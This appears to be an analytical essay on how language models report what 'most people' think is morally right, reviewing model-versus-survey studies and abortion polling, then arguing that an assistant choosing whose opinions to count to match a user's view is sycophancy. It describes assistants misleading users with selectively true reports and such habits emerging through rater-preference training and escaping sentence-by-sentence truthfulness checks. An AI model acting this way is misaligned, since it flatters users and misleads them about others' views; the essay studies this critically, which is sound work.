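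In the study, the "AI" that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the human majority did, and the one that gave no reasons influenced them less. People on the video call often conformed aloud but not in private. About 56% of their spoken answers differed from their private written answers, compared with 2.6% in the group that heard the "AI" give reasons.

There are reasons to be cautious about these results. The researchers' index measures how far answers fall from "predicted" answers, which they say they took from the control group. They interpret a low score as conformity, but they wrote the script to oppose the control group's answers, so it isn't clear what a low score means. Each group had about 40 people, so the lack of a significant difference between the AI with reasons and the human majority doesn't show that the two were equally influential. The "AI" also gave its own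 moral verdicts and never said what most people think, so Venerina and colleagues did not test consensus reports.

### Abortion in all four populations

The table gives survey results on whether abortion is wrong for each of the four candidate populations, with two examples of a user's community. The surveys worded their questions differently, so a gap of a few points between rows from different surveys means little. The two community rows and Pew's national row come from the same survey, so readers can compare them directly.

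| Population | People counted | Result | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global majority | Adults in 25 countries, weighted by population | About 60% morally unacceptable (rough calculation) | National figures from Evans and colleagues, early 2025 |
| National public | U.S. adults | 47% morally wrong, 21% acceptable, 31% not a moral issue | Evans and Corichi, March 2025 |
| National public | U.S. adults | 41% morally wrong, 49% acceptable, 8% depends | Gallup, May 2026 |
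| Moral philosophers (nearest available group) | Academic philosophers of all specialties | 13.1% impermissible, 81.7% permissible (first trimester, no special circumstances) | PhilPapers Survey, October–November 2020 |
| User's community | U.S. Catholics | 55% morally wrong, 17% acceptable, 27% not a moral issue | Evans and Corichi, March 2025 |
| User's community | Religiously unaffiliated U.S. adults | 23% morally wrong, 33% acceptable, 42% not a moral issue | Pew Research Center, March 2025 |

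## Whose moral opinion language models report by default

A language model's default population is the one whose opinion best matches the model's consensus reports when it has no information about the user. Opinion on abortion differs so much between the four candidate populations that a model's report of the consensus on abortion could show which one it is describing. Many studies compare models with surveys, but few examine consensus reports, so most of their findings are only indirect evidence about the default population.

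### Own answers, estimates and consensus reports

A user who asks "Is abortion wrong?" wants the model's own answer. "What share of Nigerian adults think abortion is wrong?" calls for an estimate about a named group. "Do most people think abortion is wrong?" calls for a report of consensus but doesn't name a population, so the model has to choose one. A model could answer "no", "about 86%" and "yes" to these questions without contradicting itself.

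Models answer differently when asked what is right than when asked what people do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) presented six models with cases in which someone witnesses a crime by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. Each prompt ended by asking whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, or whether the model itself would. The typical share of answers in favor of reporting was above 90% for every model when the question was whether reporting is right. The share was much lower when the question was whether people report the crime, and it depended heavily on how close the witness was to the criminal. The models' answers about what they would do were closer to their answers about what is right than to their predictions about people.

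The question "Do people report it?" doesn't specify a population, so an answer comes close to reporting a consensus without saying whose it is. But the question is about behavior, not moral opinion, and nobody compared the models' answers with a survey. The only human check was a pilot in which four annotators judged whether 80 of the cases *should* be reported, not whether people do report them. The study does show that a model's own moral answers are a poor guide to what it will say about other people, which matters here because most of the research measures models' own answers.

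### Whose opinions the models' own answers resemble

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew's polls of Americans. They recorded the probability that the model assigned to each answer, which gave them a distribution to compare with the shares of people who chose each one. For a question with N answers in order, the score is

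1 − W/(N − 1),

where W is the average number of steps along the scale by which the model's answers would have to move to match the people's. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-step scale. A model that always answers "a fair amount" is one step away and scores about 0.67, while one that always answers "not at all" is three steps away and scores 0. The overall score is the average across questions.

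On most topics, the models' opinions matched those of the American public about as well as Democrats' and Republicans' opinions on climate change match each other. Each of the 60 demographic groups in the study was closer to the public's opinions than any of the models were. Training on human feedback made the match worse and moved the models towards the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthy people. Every model matched the opinions of people aged 65 and over, Mormons and widowed people poorly.

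These models are now old, and Santurkar and colleagues compared them only with Americans, so they couldn't have found that a model matched Brazilians better. *Which Humans?* used psychological tests to compare models with people across countries. It found that models performed most like people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies, and that the resemblance fell quickly with cultural distance from those societies (a correlation of −0.70).

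Changing the language of the question doesn't remove this pattern. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on the World Values Survey's questions about what can be justified, using the languages in which the survey was conducted in each country. The researchers asked each question ten times per language and averaged the answers. The answers varied between languages but matched local opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. On abortion, homosexuality, divorce and similar issues, they clustered around the range typical of WEIRD countries.

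The direction of the error on those issues is unclear. Vicario and colleagues write that the model was more restrictive than people outside WEIRD countries. That is hard to reconcile with the model's answers being near WEIRD values, since people in WEIRD countries are generally more permissive on abortion and homosexuality.

The same model doesn't answer like a Westerner on every issue. It condemned bribery, tax cheating and fare dodging almost without exception, and more strongly than people did in most countries, including WEIRD ones. Its answers on these issues don't closely match those of any large population.

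### Agreement falls as people disagree

Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) also tested models' own answers in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, using 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit advice forum. They asked each of ten models for as many verdicts on each dilemma as humans had given, then compared the shares of human and model verdicts that called the behavior acceptable. OpenAI's models came closest, with an average gap of 25 percentage points. Pooling verdicts from several models reduced the gap to 22 points.

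The models matched the forum closely when nearly all its users agreed, but the gap rose to about 34 points for OpenAI's models when users split almost evenly. The models also justified their verdicts with a narrower set of values than people did. Their ten most common values made up 82% of all the values they cited, compared with 35% for the ten that people cited most. Autonomy accounted for 22% of the values the models cited and under 6% of those people cited.

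Some of the fall in agreement is arithmetic, because a model that always gives the majority's verdict is off by 5 points when people split 95 to 5 and by 45 points when they split 55 to 45. Russo and colleagues found that models often settled on a single verdict in the divided cases. So how often a model repeats a verdict is a poor measure of how many people share it. A user who asks for advice on a dilemma may get an equally firm answer whether or not the dilemma divides the public.

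Repeating a question 500 times and counting the answers measures how much a model's answers vary, which has no obvious connection to how much people disagree. The result therefore doesn't show that the model would misstate the split in people's opinions if someone asked for it.

### Asking for the mean and the spread

The alternative is to ask the model for the distribution of human judgments. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared this method with repeated questioning. They had 727 Americans rate 144 moral scenarios on a scale from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). They then asked 500 times for the models' own ratings, using GPT-5, two older OpenAI models and Alibaba's Qwen-3-32B. In separate prompts, they asked for the average and standard deviation of human ratings, or for the share of people who would choose each number.

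Asking a model directly for the distribution of opinion generally came closer to the real one than questioning it repeatedly did. The best form of the question depended on the model. GPT-5 did well when asked for shares. GPT-3.5 did badly with shares and better when asked for the mean and standard deviation. Qwen-3-32B gave usable shares for only 81 of the 144 scenarios.

For a consensus report, the shares are more useful than the mean and standard deviation. Suppose half of a population rates an act −3 and the other half rates it 3. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 3. Dillion and colleagues turned such estimates into a bell curve cut off at the ends of the scale, which in this case would put nearly half the population between −1 and 1, where nobody is. Abortion may well divide some countries like this. To report that "most people think it is wrong", an assistant needs the share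 of people who rate the act below zero, which the mean doesn't provide.

The models' own ratings also correlated closely with the average American rating, from 0.93 for GPT-3.5 to 0.97 for GPT-5. Santurkar and her colleagues found a poor fit, but they measured something different. A high correlation requires only that the model rank the scenarios much as people do on average, and the scenarios included both helping and harming. Santurkar's score also penalizes a model for missing the spread of opinion, and many of the Pew questions it uses are politically contested.

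Dillion and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 to estimate the average answers in named countries to 36 questions on family and gender roles. The questions came from the International Social Survey Programme, which samples adults in 32 countries. The data came out after both models' training ended, so the models can't have memorized the answers. GPT-4.1's estimates had a correlation of 0.60 with the real averages and a typical error of about two-thirds of a point on the answer scale. Llama 3.3's had a correlation of 0.50 and a slightly smaller typical error.

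The models' accuracy didn't divide neatly between Western and non-Western countries. GPT-4.1 was most accurate for the United States, Italy, Hungary, Sweden and Germany, but it did badly for Denmark, France, Taiwan and Japan. Llama did best for India and South Africa. Both models did well for the United States and badly for Japan and France.

Dillion and colleagues found that the models' confidence did not predict their errors well, but the models predicted fairly well how much people would disagree. This suggests an assistant might be more reliable when it reports that opinion is divided than when it reports which side has a 55% majority.

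### Underestimating Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia

*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of named countries, found a clearer regional pattern. It asked models how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a moral questionnaire, then compared the estimates with real answers. Respondents to the questionnaire rate statements from 1 to 5, which measures how strongly they endorse six values: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity.

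Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports that the human sample in the published version was 90,802 people, which the researchers adjusted to match each country's mix of ages and sexes. They put every question to several OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, ten times per country, which produced 103,680 answers. They ran similar tests on Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro.

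The OpenAI models tended to overestimate how strongly people in the United States, Canada and Australia endorse moral values overall, and to underestimate how strongly people in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia do. Among individual values, the models most consistently overestimated support for care and underestimated support for purity.

Zewail and colleagues measured the error for each country by treating the six averages as coordinates and calculating the distance between the model's point and the real one. An estimate half a point off on all six values would be about 1.2 away. The distances were largest in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. Neither Dolan nor the paper's abstract gives the actual distances, so the direction of the errors is better documented than their size.

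Language doesn't seem to explain the result. The researchers surveyed another 4,666 people across nine countries in local languages, including Arabic and Urdu, and prompted the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated the non-Western populations. A different questionnaire, with data from 63 countries, showed the same pattern.

Other factors may explain part of the gap. The main sample came from the internet, so it probably overrepresents educated and well-connected people, especially in poorer countries. People in some countries may also choose high numbers on a five-point scale more readily than people in others. If so, some of the concern that the models seem to underestimate reflects how people use the scale. The models are also no longer current, but *EvalMORAAL* (2025), which compared 20 models with survey results from dozens of countries, also found a closer fit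 in Western regions than elsewhere, although the best models tracked the surveys well.

The study also measured values rather than judgments about particular acts. A model that underestimates how much Nigerians care about purity might also underestimate how many of them call homosexuality unacceptable (96%), but Zewail and colleagues didn't test that.

### Group opinion inside a model and in its answers

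A model may give a wrong estimate because it contains no good information about a group, or because it contains some and fails to use it. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities by looking inside Mistral-7B, a small model from the French company Mistral.

He took 169 groups of Americans defined by two traits, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats under 30, and used Pew data to calculate how much each pair of groups differed in its opinions. He then gave the model a description of each group and calculated how far apart its internal states were for each pair. If the model represents the groups accurately, its internal states should be farther apart for pairs that disagree more in surveys. The correlation between the two distances was about 0.6 for the best combinations of traits, even after correcting for having searched more than a thousand locations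 in the model for the best one. It was much weaker for groups defined by race and religion.

The model made little use of this map when answering. Telling it to answer as a member of a different group changed its predicted answers by less than 2% of their total error. The group was a role assigned to the model in the prompt, not a fact about the user. In one example, young adults and people aged 50 to 64 differed by 11 points in the survey, but switching the model from one group to the other moved its answer by only 1.7 points. A simple statistical tool trained to estimate opinions from one small part of the model came 21% to 31% closer to the survey results than the model's own answers did.

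The map matches the survey only when averaged over hundreds of questions. The tool recovered almost nothing about which group was more in favor on any particular question. Robbani got better predictions by ignoring the group and averaging other groups' real answers to the same question.

Robbani intervened in the internal states of only this one small model, so large current assistants may use the information they contain much better. But the result suggests that an answer beginning "Most evangelicals think..." could be the model's usual answer with the group's name attached.

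### Is there one population behind the "average"?

The studies so far compare models' answers with survey results. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, devised a test that doesn't need a survey, because it checks whether a model's answers about "average" opinion could describe any population at all.

Suppose a population contains only men and women, and the men on average rate a claim's harmfulness 2 out of 6 while the women rate it 4. The average for the whole population must be between 2 and 4, however many men there are. If a model gives 2 for men, 4 for women and 5 for the average person, no population could have produced those answers. In general,

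average = *q* × (men's average) + (1 − *q*) × (women's average),

where *q* is the share of men and has to be between 0 and 1. An average of 5 would require *q* to be −0.5.

A stricter version of the test requires *q*, the share of men, to be the same for every claim on a topic. If the model gives 2 for men, 4 for women and 3 for the average on one claim, then *q* is one half. If it gives 1, 5 and 4.6 on the next, *q* is one tenth. Each average is possible on its own, but they can't both describe the same population, because its share of men doesn't change between claims.

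Neumann and colleagues tested judgments of harm rather than of right and wrong. They asked six models to rate how harmful various claims would be to specific groups, giving the ratings they would expect from men, from women and from an average person. They used four wordings for the average person and covered four divisive topics, which gave them 96 combinations of model, topic and wording to check.

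The average passed the basic test on at least 80% of claims in only 12 of the 96 cases, and on at least 90% in only 2. The ratings were compatible with a single fixed population in 19 cases. On abortion, only a version of GPT-3.5 gave ratings compatible with a fixed population, while the newer GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini did not. Neumann and colleagues also checked whether the models' differences between men and women were plausible. None of the nine models in the full study passed the whole assessment.

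Some of these failures may be less serious than they look. If a model gives men 3.0 and women 3.1, an average of 3.2 is outside the permitted range, but it would hardly mislead anyone. Some of the passes are also weak. For Amazon's Titan model, every value of *q* from 0 to 1 was compatible with the ratings on some topics, so the test couldn't distinguish a population of men from a population of women.

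Even a clear pass wouldn't identify the reference population. Nigeria and Norway are both about half male, so a *q* of one half fits either. The test can only rule out a coherent reference population, which it did for most combinations of model, topic and wording, at least for judgments of harm.

### What is known about the default population

The most natural guess is that models report Western, and perhaps American, opinion by default. Several models' own answers resemble Western opinion most, and both models that Dillion and colleagues tested on named countries were relatively accurate about the United States. A model whose default meaning of "people" comes from whatever is most common in its training text would probably lean Western too.

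But the guess depends on inferring a model's reports about others from its own answers, which these studies don't support. In the whistleblowing cases, models distinguish between the two. A model that accurately reports Americans' opinions when asked about Americans also may not include those opinions when the question names no group.

None of these studies collected models' unqualified statements about what most people think is right and compared them with survey results from several populations. Researchers could easily do this. Without giving a model any information about the user, they could ask it what percentage of people think each of a list of acts is wrong, then find the population whose survey results are closest to its answers on average. The table shows this comparison for an invented model on three issues, using the 2025 Pew figures.

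| | Abortion | Affairs | Homosexuality | Average gap from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model's answer | 45% | 88% | 37% | |
| U.S. adults | 47% | 90% | 39% | 2 points |
| Median of 25 countries | 32% | 77% | 28% | 11 points |
| 25 countries, by population | 60% | 78% | 52% | about 13 points |
| Sweden | 5% | 77% | 5% | about 28 points |

Among these candidates, this model's default population would be American. The comparison depends mostly on abortion and homosexuality, so a real study would need many issues on which the candidate populations disagree.

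A test would also have to ask questions the way they come up in ordinary conversation. A model that gives 45% when asked for a number might still tell a user that "most people think abortion is wrong", which fits the population-weighted figure but not the American one. The population that best fits the model's answers could also change with the issue or the language of the question. If it changed often enough, the model would have no default population, and users couldn't tell from one answer whose opinion the next one described.

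## When fitting the population to the user becomes sycophancy

Suppose Ruth and Daniel live in the same American town, and both ask an assistant, "Is abortion morally wrong?" Ruth is Catholic and thinks it is, while Daniel has no religion and thinks it isn't. The assistant has stored this information from earlier conversations with them. It tells Ruth, "Most people think it's wrong," and tells Daniel, "Most people don't think it's wrong."

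Both answers are true of some group. In Pew's March 2025 survey, 55% of American Catholics called abortion morally wrong, compared with 23% of Americans with no religious affiliation. Each answer also holds for a much larger group. Ruth's fits the 25 countries in Pew's international survey, if the rough population-weighted figure of 60% is right. Daniel's fits American adults, 52% of whom did not call abortion wrong. But Ruth and Daniel asked the same question in the same words, and each now believes that most people share their view.

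Sycophancy means shaping an answer to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy or independent judgement. Familiar examples are praising a bad poem or giving up a correct answer because the user objects. If the assistant flattered Ruth and Daniel, it did so by choosing whose opinions to count. It didn't praise bad work, give up a correct answer, endorse either opinion or misstate a survey.

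### What a fact-checker would miss

A fact-checker who saw only Ruth's conversation would ask whether the sentence is true of any group she might have meant, find the Catholic or international figure, and approve it. They would approve Daniel's answer too. Only someone who compared the two conversations would notice anything odd. A newspaper couldn't change the population to suit each reader in this way, because its Catholic and atheist subscribers read the same page.

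Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) warned in *Truthful AI* that a conversational system could choose its words for each user, deceiving the people who know least about a topic while telling the truth to anyone who would notice. Their main proposal, however, is a standard for individual statements, under which AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognized as such.

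This is a standard of "narrow" truthfulness. It disregards why the system made a statement and how any particular listener reacts, and it almost never requires the system to volunteer information. Evans and colleagues also want AI systems to be "broadly" truthful, which includes not misleading people with true statements. They don't base their standard on broad truthfulness because it is too vague for developers to know what it requires or for outsiders to check. That is sensible for a standard that institutions would enforce, but it means that neither the assistant's reason for counting Catholics nor Ruth's mistaken impression would be held against the answer.

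Some unqualified reports could still fail the standard because of how it handles ambiguity. "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" means tallest but false if it means largest in volume. Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators score each reading for accuracy, weight that score by how likely listeners are to understand the statement that way, and add up the results. The table applies this method to Ruth's and Daniel's answers, with invented weights and scores.

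| Reading of "most people" | Weight | Accuracy of Ruth's answer | Accuracy of Daniel's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| The world's adults | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| The user's religious group | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.33 | 0.69 |

If evaluators required a score of at least 0.5, they would fault Ruth's answer and pass Daniel's, even though the assistant treated both users the same way. Daniel's answer passes only because American opinion leans slightly towards his side. Scoring sentences one at a time can catch a misleading "most people", but it can't detect that the assistant tells everyone what they already think.

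Evaluators would also have to decide whether the assistant was negligent. One method in *Truthful AI* compares the assistant's statement with what similar AI systems say in the same situation. If every commercial assistant had learned to fit the population to the user, that comparison would make the habit look normal. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that evaluators could develop their own system for comparison.

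Ruth could also question the assistant. Evans and colleagues call this "truthfulness amplification" and give examples such as "Did you select that statement to convince me of anything?" Ruth would only need to ask "Which people did you count?", as long as the assistant answered truthfully. An assistant's account of its own reasons is harder to check without reliable tools for looking inside it. Ruth also has no particular reason to ask, since the answer agrees with her and doesn't look doubtful.

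### An argument that the assistant was sycophantic

The case against the assistant can be set out in four steps:

1. Ruth takes the report as evidence that doesn't depend on her own opinion.
2. The assistant counted a particular group because most of its members agree with her.
3. It didn't tell her which group it had counted.
4. So the report misleads her by flattering her.

Ruth probably takes the report as independent evidence. She may believe that majorities are right about morality, or she may only want to know how other people would react to her opinion. Either way, the report is useful only if it would have been different had people's opinions been different.

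There are exceptions. A user who knows that the assistant tailors its answers can discount them. Another user may want comfort and not care about evidence. If Ruth learned her opinion at church, even an honest count of Catholics would give her less independent evidence than she supposes, because the church would have influenced both her and the people counted.

It is much harder to show that the assistant counted Catholics *because* they agree with Ruth. It might have counted them because it took her church to be the community whose norms she has to live with, which can be a good reason. The answer Ruth got doesn't show which reason applied, and neither does comparing it with Daniel's, since the two differ in religion as well as in opinion.

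Evans and colleagues offer a way to think about a system's reasons without assuming that it has intentions. They define an AI "lie" as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth. More precisely, a false statement is a lie if, as circumstances vary, it changes with whatever would benefit the speaker but hardly changes with the facts. The definition covers only falsehoods, but the same test works for a true report about an unnamed group.

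Applied to populations, it gives this test: *an assistant's choice of population is sycophantic if the assistant would have counted different people had it believed the user held the opposite opinion, with her question, reasons for asking and group memberships unchanged.* An assistant can be sycophantic by this test without wanting anything. An assistant that counts Catholics for every Catholic who asks about her parish is not sycophantic by this test, even if the answer pleases some of them.

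Without the words "American Catholics", Ruth can easily take the report to be about Americans in general.

Misleading a user and flattering her are separate faults. If an assistant counts only Catholics without telling a Catholic user who disagrees with them, it may mislead her about the country, but it doesn't flatter her. An assistant that openly looks for a group that agrees with her is flattering her, though it doesn't necessarily mislead her. Ruth's assistant did both if its choice of group depended on her opinion.

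### A majority for almost any opinion

Choosing the population after learning the user's opinion destroys most of the report's value as evidence. Suppose an assistant can choose among four populations, such as the world, the nation, moral philosophers and the user's community. Suppose also that each is equally likely to lean either way on a moral question, independently of the others. The chance that all four lean against a given opinion is (1/2)⁴, or one in sixteen. The chance that at least one majority supports it is therefore

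1 − (1/2)⁴ = 15/16, or about 94%.

The opposite opinion is equally likely to have a majority in at least one population. Both opinions have one unless all four populations lean the same way, so the assistant could truthfully tell both Ruth and Daniel that "most people" agree with them on seven questions out of eight. The assistant is even more likely to find a supporting majority if it can choose among a user's many communities. With ten independent groups, at least one has a majority that supports a given opinion 99.9% of the time.

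The 94% is only an illustration, because real populations aren't independent. American Catholics are part of the American public, which is part of the world, and people in all three groups read some of the same news and argue about the same cases. If the four populations always leaned the same way, an assistant could find a majority for a given opinion only half the time. If they always leaned the same way on half of all questions and were independent on the rest, it could do so about 72% of the time.

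The room for flattery also depends on the issue. Someone who thinks extramarital affairs are acceptable is hard to flatter with a national figure, because almost every national public condemns them. Abortion leaves far more room, because philosophers lean the opposite way from the population-weighted figure and American religious groups fall on both sides.

To see what Ruth loses, suppose she wants to know whether most of her colleagues share her opinion, and initially puts the chance at 50%. Suppose also that each of the four populations independently has a 60% chance of leaning the same way as her colleagues. If the assistant had chosen one population before learning her opinion, hearing that it agrees with her should raise her estimate from 50% to 60%.

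Now suppose the assistant looks for any population that agrees with her. It finds one with probability 1 − 0.4⁴, or 97%, if her colleagues are on her side, and with probability 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%, if they aren't. Since she would have heard nearly the same thing either way, the report should raise her estimate only to

0.974/(0.974 + 0.870), or about 53%.

Ruth doesn't know how the assistant chose a population, so she raises her confidence to 60% when the evidence justifies only 53%. The error matters most when her colleagues disagree with her. In that case, an assistant that had settled on one population in advance would wrongly reassure her 40% of the time, but this one does so 87% of the time.

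*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a similar problem mathematically. A user is trying to work out how something behaves, and an AI system gives her examples drawn from what her hypothesis predicts instead of from what actually happens. Suppose the true rule for a series of numbers is "any increasing sequence", but she guesses "even numbers that go up by two". If the AI system shows her only sequences that fit her guess, such as 8, 10, 12, every example is accurate but none shows her that the guess is wrong. Even a perfectly rational agent would tend to become more confident in the wrong rule.

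The study also had people look for a rule. One group saw random sequences, including some that fit the true rule but contradicted what the person expected. The sycophantic examples left those out. Populations that disagree with Ruth are like the unexpected sequences, because she would need to hear about them to find out that she is wrong about other people.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) is more reassuring. It acknowledges that sycophantic AI could give individual users confirmatory feedback on a large scale, but concludes that the evidence it presents "should assuage such worries". That bears on how much harm sycophancy does, but it doesn't supply the missing information. Ruth may ignore the assistant's report and come to no harm, but she still hasn't learned what her colleagues think.

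### A Catholic who disagrees with most Catholics

Clare is an American Catholic who has told the assistant that she thinks abortion is morally acceptable. She is going to speak at a parish meeting and asks whether most people think abortion is wrong. The assistant has good reason to take "most people" to mean Catholics, because Clare needs to know what her audience is likely to think. No poll covers her parish, so the closest useful answer is that 55% of American Catholics think abortion is wrong, which suggests that most of her audience probably disagrees with her.

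A sycophantic assistant could count American adults or academic philosophers instead of Catholics, since both groups tend to agree with Clare. "Most people don't think it's wrong" would then be true of the group it counted, but it wouldn't help her at the parish meeting, where she might expect people to agree with her.

If Ruth were preparing for the same meeting, both assistants would tell her the same thing, because the relevant group already agrees with her. Testing whether an assistant picks a group because it is relevant or because it will please the user therefore requires people like Clare, who disagree with their own communities. The Catholic figures show that such people aren't rare.

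A test for sycophancy should state the user's opinion as well as her religion, and vary the two separately. If the assistant is told only that Clare is Catholic, it might guess that she opposes abortion, count Catholics to please her, and give the right answer for a bad reason.

Even an assistant that always reports the majority view in the user's own community, regardless of her own view, will tell most users that the majority agrees with them, because a majority is by definition most of a group's members. Assuming that users resemble the people Pew surveyed, if the assistant always reported whether most American adults call abortion wrong, about 52% of American users would hear that the majority agreed with them. If it counted each user's religious group instead, the share would be about 55% of Catholics, 60% of Protestants and 75% of those with no affiliation.

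A fixed rule like this isn't sycophantic by the test above, because Clare gets the same answer as Ruth. But users would hear agreement more often than they would with a national count, especially in groups whose members mostly think alike. Neither Ruth nor Daniel would learn from it that Americans are almost evenly divided. So even when the assistant isn't choosing a population to please the user, it needs a reason to count her community beyond knowing that she belongs to it.

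### Changing the details

**The assistant names the population.** It tells Ruth, "Most American Catholics think it's wrong." She is now much less likely to misjudge the country's opinion. But she asked a general question, and the assistant may still have picked Catholics because they agree with her. Naming them doesn't show her that it passed over other groups. Adding a few words, such as "Americans as a whole are closely divided," would correct this. If the assistant leaves them out only for users who would dislike them, it is still being somewhat sycophantic, but Ruth can see that the claim covers only Catholics and ask about other groups.

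If Ruth asks "What do most Catholics think?", an answer about Catholics isn't sycophantic, even if it pleases her, because she asked about that population. Anthropic's constitution for Claude treats a similar case as honest. Claude may explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot can predict anything, because the context makes clear that it is answering within the practice of tarot.

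The tarot example could also apply when Ruth asks what "people" think during a conversation about Catholic teaching. It doesn't apply when the only Catholic context is a six-month-old note about her church that she has forgotten, because, unlike someone asking about a tarot card, she wouldn't know that her question was being understood as one within Catholicism.

She might also say, "Find me a group in which most people agree with me." The assistant can do that honestly, because she told it how to choose the group and knows it isn't a fair sample.

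**The assistant guesses wrong.** A journalist with no religion asks several questions about baptism and Lent for an article. The assistant concludes that she is a Catholic who opposes abortion and tells her that most people think it's wrong. She disagrees, so the answer doesn't flatter her, but it is still sycophantic because the assistant chose whose opinions to count based on its guess about hers. The answer also misinforms her, and she is poorly placed to object because she doesn't know what the assistant has assumed about her.

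**The user needs kindness.** A woman who has had an abortion asks whether most people think she did something wrong. Reciting the figures least favorable to her would be cruel and wouldn't necessarily be more honest. Askell and colleagues discuss a user whose pet died of a preventable illness. Claude shouldn't necessarily say that nothing could have been done, but it can point out that things are clearer in hindsight than they were to the owner at the time. Similarly, if the woman is American, an assistant can begin with the fact that about half of American adults don't call abortion morally wrong. In Indonesia, where 93% call it unacceptable, the assistant would have to comfort her without claiming that most people there agree with her choice. Kindness can affect what the assistant says first and how it says it, but it doesn't justify letting her think that one group's opinion is everyone's.

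**An assistant can learn to please users without anyone intending it.** Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and raters may prefer reports of majority opinion that agree with their own views. Even a slight preference could make most reports agree with the user. Suppose an assistant is at first equally likely to report a majority that agrees with the user and one that doesn't. Raters approve of 60% of the agreeing reports and 50% of the others, and each round of training multiplies the odds of an agreeing report by 60/50. After ten rounds, 86% of the assistant's reports agree with the user, and after twenty, 97% do.

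Real training doesn't work this neatly, and developers can penalize sycophancy directly. But the example shows how an assistant could come to fit populations to users without any plan to. Ruth would lose as much evidence as if someone had intended it. It makes little sense to blame the assistant for bad motives, so responsibility falls instead on the company that trained it, which chose what to reward and can check the result.

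### The case for fitting the population to the user

People routinely choose their words so that a particular listener can work out what they mean from shared knowledge. The psychologist Herbert Clark and his colleagues called this "audience design". Someone talking to a fellow parishioner can say "everyone was upset about the new priest" without explaining that "everyone" means the parish. An assistant that has learned that Ruth is Catholic could be doing the same when it tells her what "most people" think.

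But audience design depends on knowledge that both sides know they share. The parishioner's listener can work out who "everyone" is, but Ruth can't if the assistant relies on a note that she has forgotten or never knew about. The defense justifies leaving the group unnamed only when the conversation has already made it obvious. If Ruth has just spent ten minutes discussing her parish, "most people there" is clear.

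Cultural respect is another argument for fitting the population to the user. A woman in Lagos who hears that "most people don't think abortion is wrong" may be getting American opinion presented as humanity's. In Nigeria, 86% of adults call abortion morally unacceptable. Treating American polls as the neutral default and Nigerian ones as a special adjustment would be unfair to her, and counting Nigerians may simply correct the mistake. It may also be the most useful approach for her, since she lives among people who mostly think abortion is wrong.

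The argument shows why an assistant shouldn't use American opinion as an unstated default, but it doesn't justify using Nigerian opinion that way. "Most people in Nigeria think it's wrong" respects her country just as much and doesn't suggest that the rest of the world agrees. It isn't especially respectful to assume that she shares the majority's opinion or couldn't bear to hear that other countries differ. Some Nigerians disagree with the 86%, and an assistant that is meant to respect Nigerian users should respect those who disagree too.

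In *Personalisation within Bounds* (2023), Hannah Rose Kirk and her colleagues make a broader case for personalization. They see benefits in adapting language models to individual users, including more user control and better service for people whom a single standard model represents poorly. They also describe risks, such as polarization, profiling and loss of privacy, and propose that governments and organizations set limits within which users can adapt a model.

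An assistant can use what it knows about Ruth without flattering her. It can choose familiar examples, skip explanations she doesn't need, or draw on Catholic arguments when she asks for them. It can also adapt to her age. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes principles for how ChatGPT should treat users aged 13 to 17. This adaptation is open and based on the user's age rather than her opinions, so it isn't sycophancy.

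A consensus report, unlike an example or a tone of voice, is a claim about other people. Ruth can reasonably decide how formal the assistant should be, but her preferences don't change how many Americans oppose abortion. Personal information, including what the assistant remembers about her, can help it work out which group she is asking about, since a Catholic preparing for a parish meeting and a voter preparing for a referendum need different counts. Once the assistant has identified the group, it should give the same figure to anyone who asks.

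Clare has as much claim to a personalized answer as Ruth does, even though she would learn from it that most Catholics disagree with her. An assistant that personalizes its answers only when users will welcome the result is flattering them.

### Which of the developers' rules covers it

OpenAI and Anthropic both tell their assistants not to be sycophantic, but neither discusses the choice of population. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI says that on objective questions, the factual aspects of an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question, and the assistant shouldn't change its stance "solely to agree with the user". On subjective questions, the assistant can set out its interpretation and assumptions and should try to give a thoughtful rationale.

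Under this division, "Is abortion morally wrong?" seems subjective and "Do most people think abortion is wrong?" seems objective. The assistant answered Ruth's moral question with a factual claim, so either instruction might apply.

The instruction for objective questions doesn't fit this case well if read literally. Ruth and Daniel phrased their question identically, and the answers differed because of what the assistant had stored about them. A defender could add that the assistant took no stance, so it had none to change, and that both of its factual claims were true. The rule's purpose still seems clear enough, because OpenAI presumably wouldn't forbid an assistant to follow an opinion in the user's question but allow it to follow the same opinion in its memory.

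The instruction for subjective questions comes closer to solving the problem, though OpenAI may not have intended it to. An assistant that sets out its interpretation and assumptions has to say whom it counted. That would protect Ruth even if nobody found out why the assistant chose Catholics. But OpenAI says only that the assistant *can* set these out.

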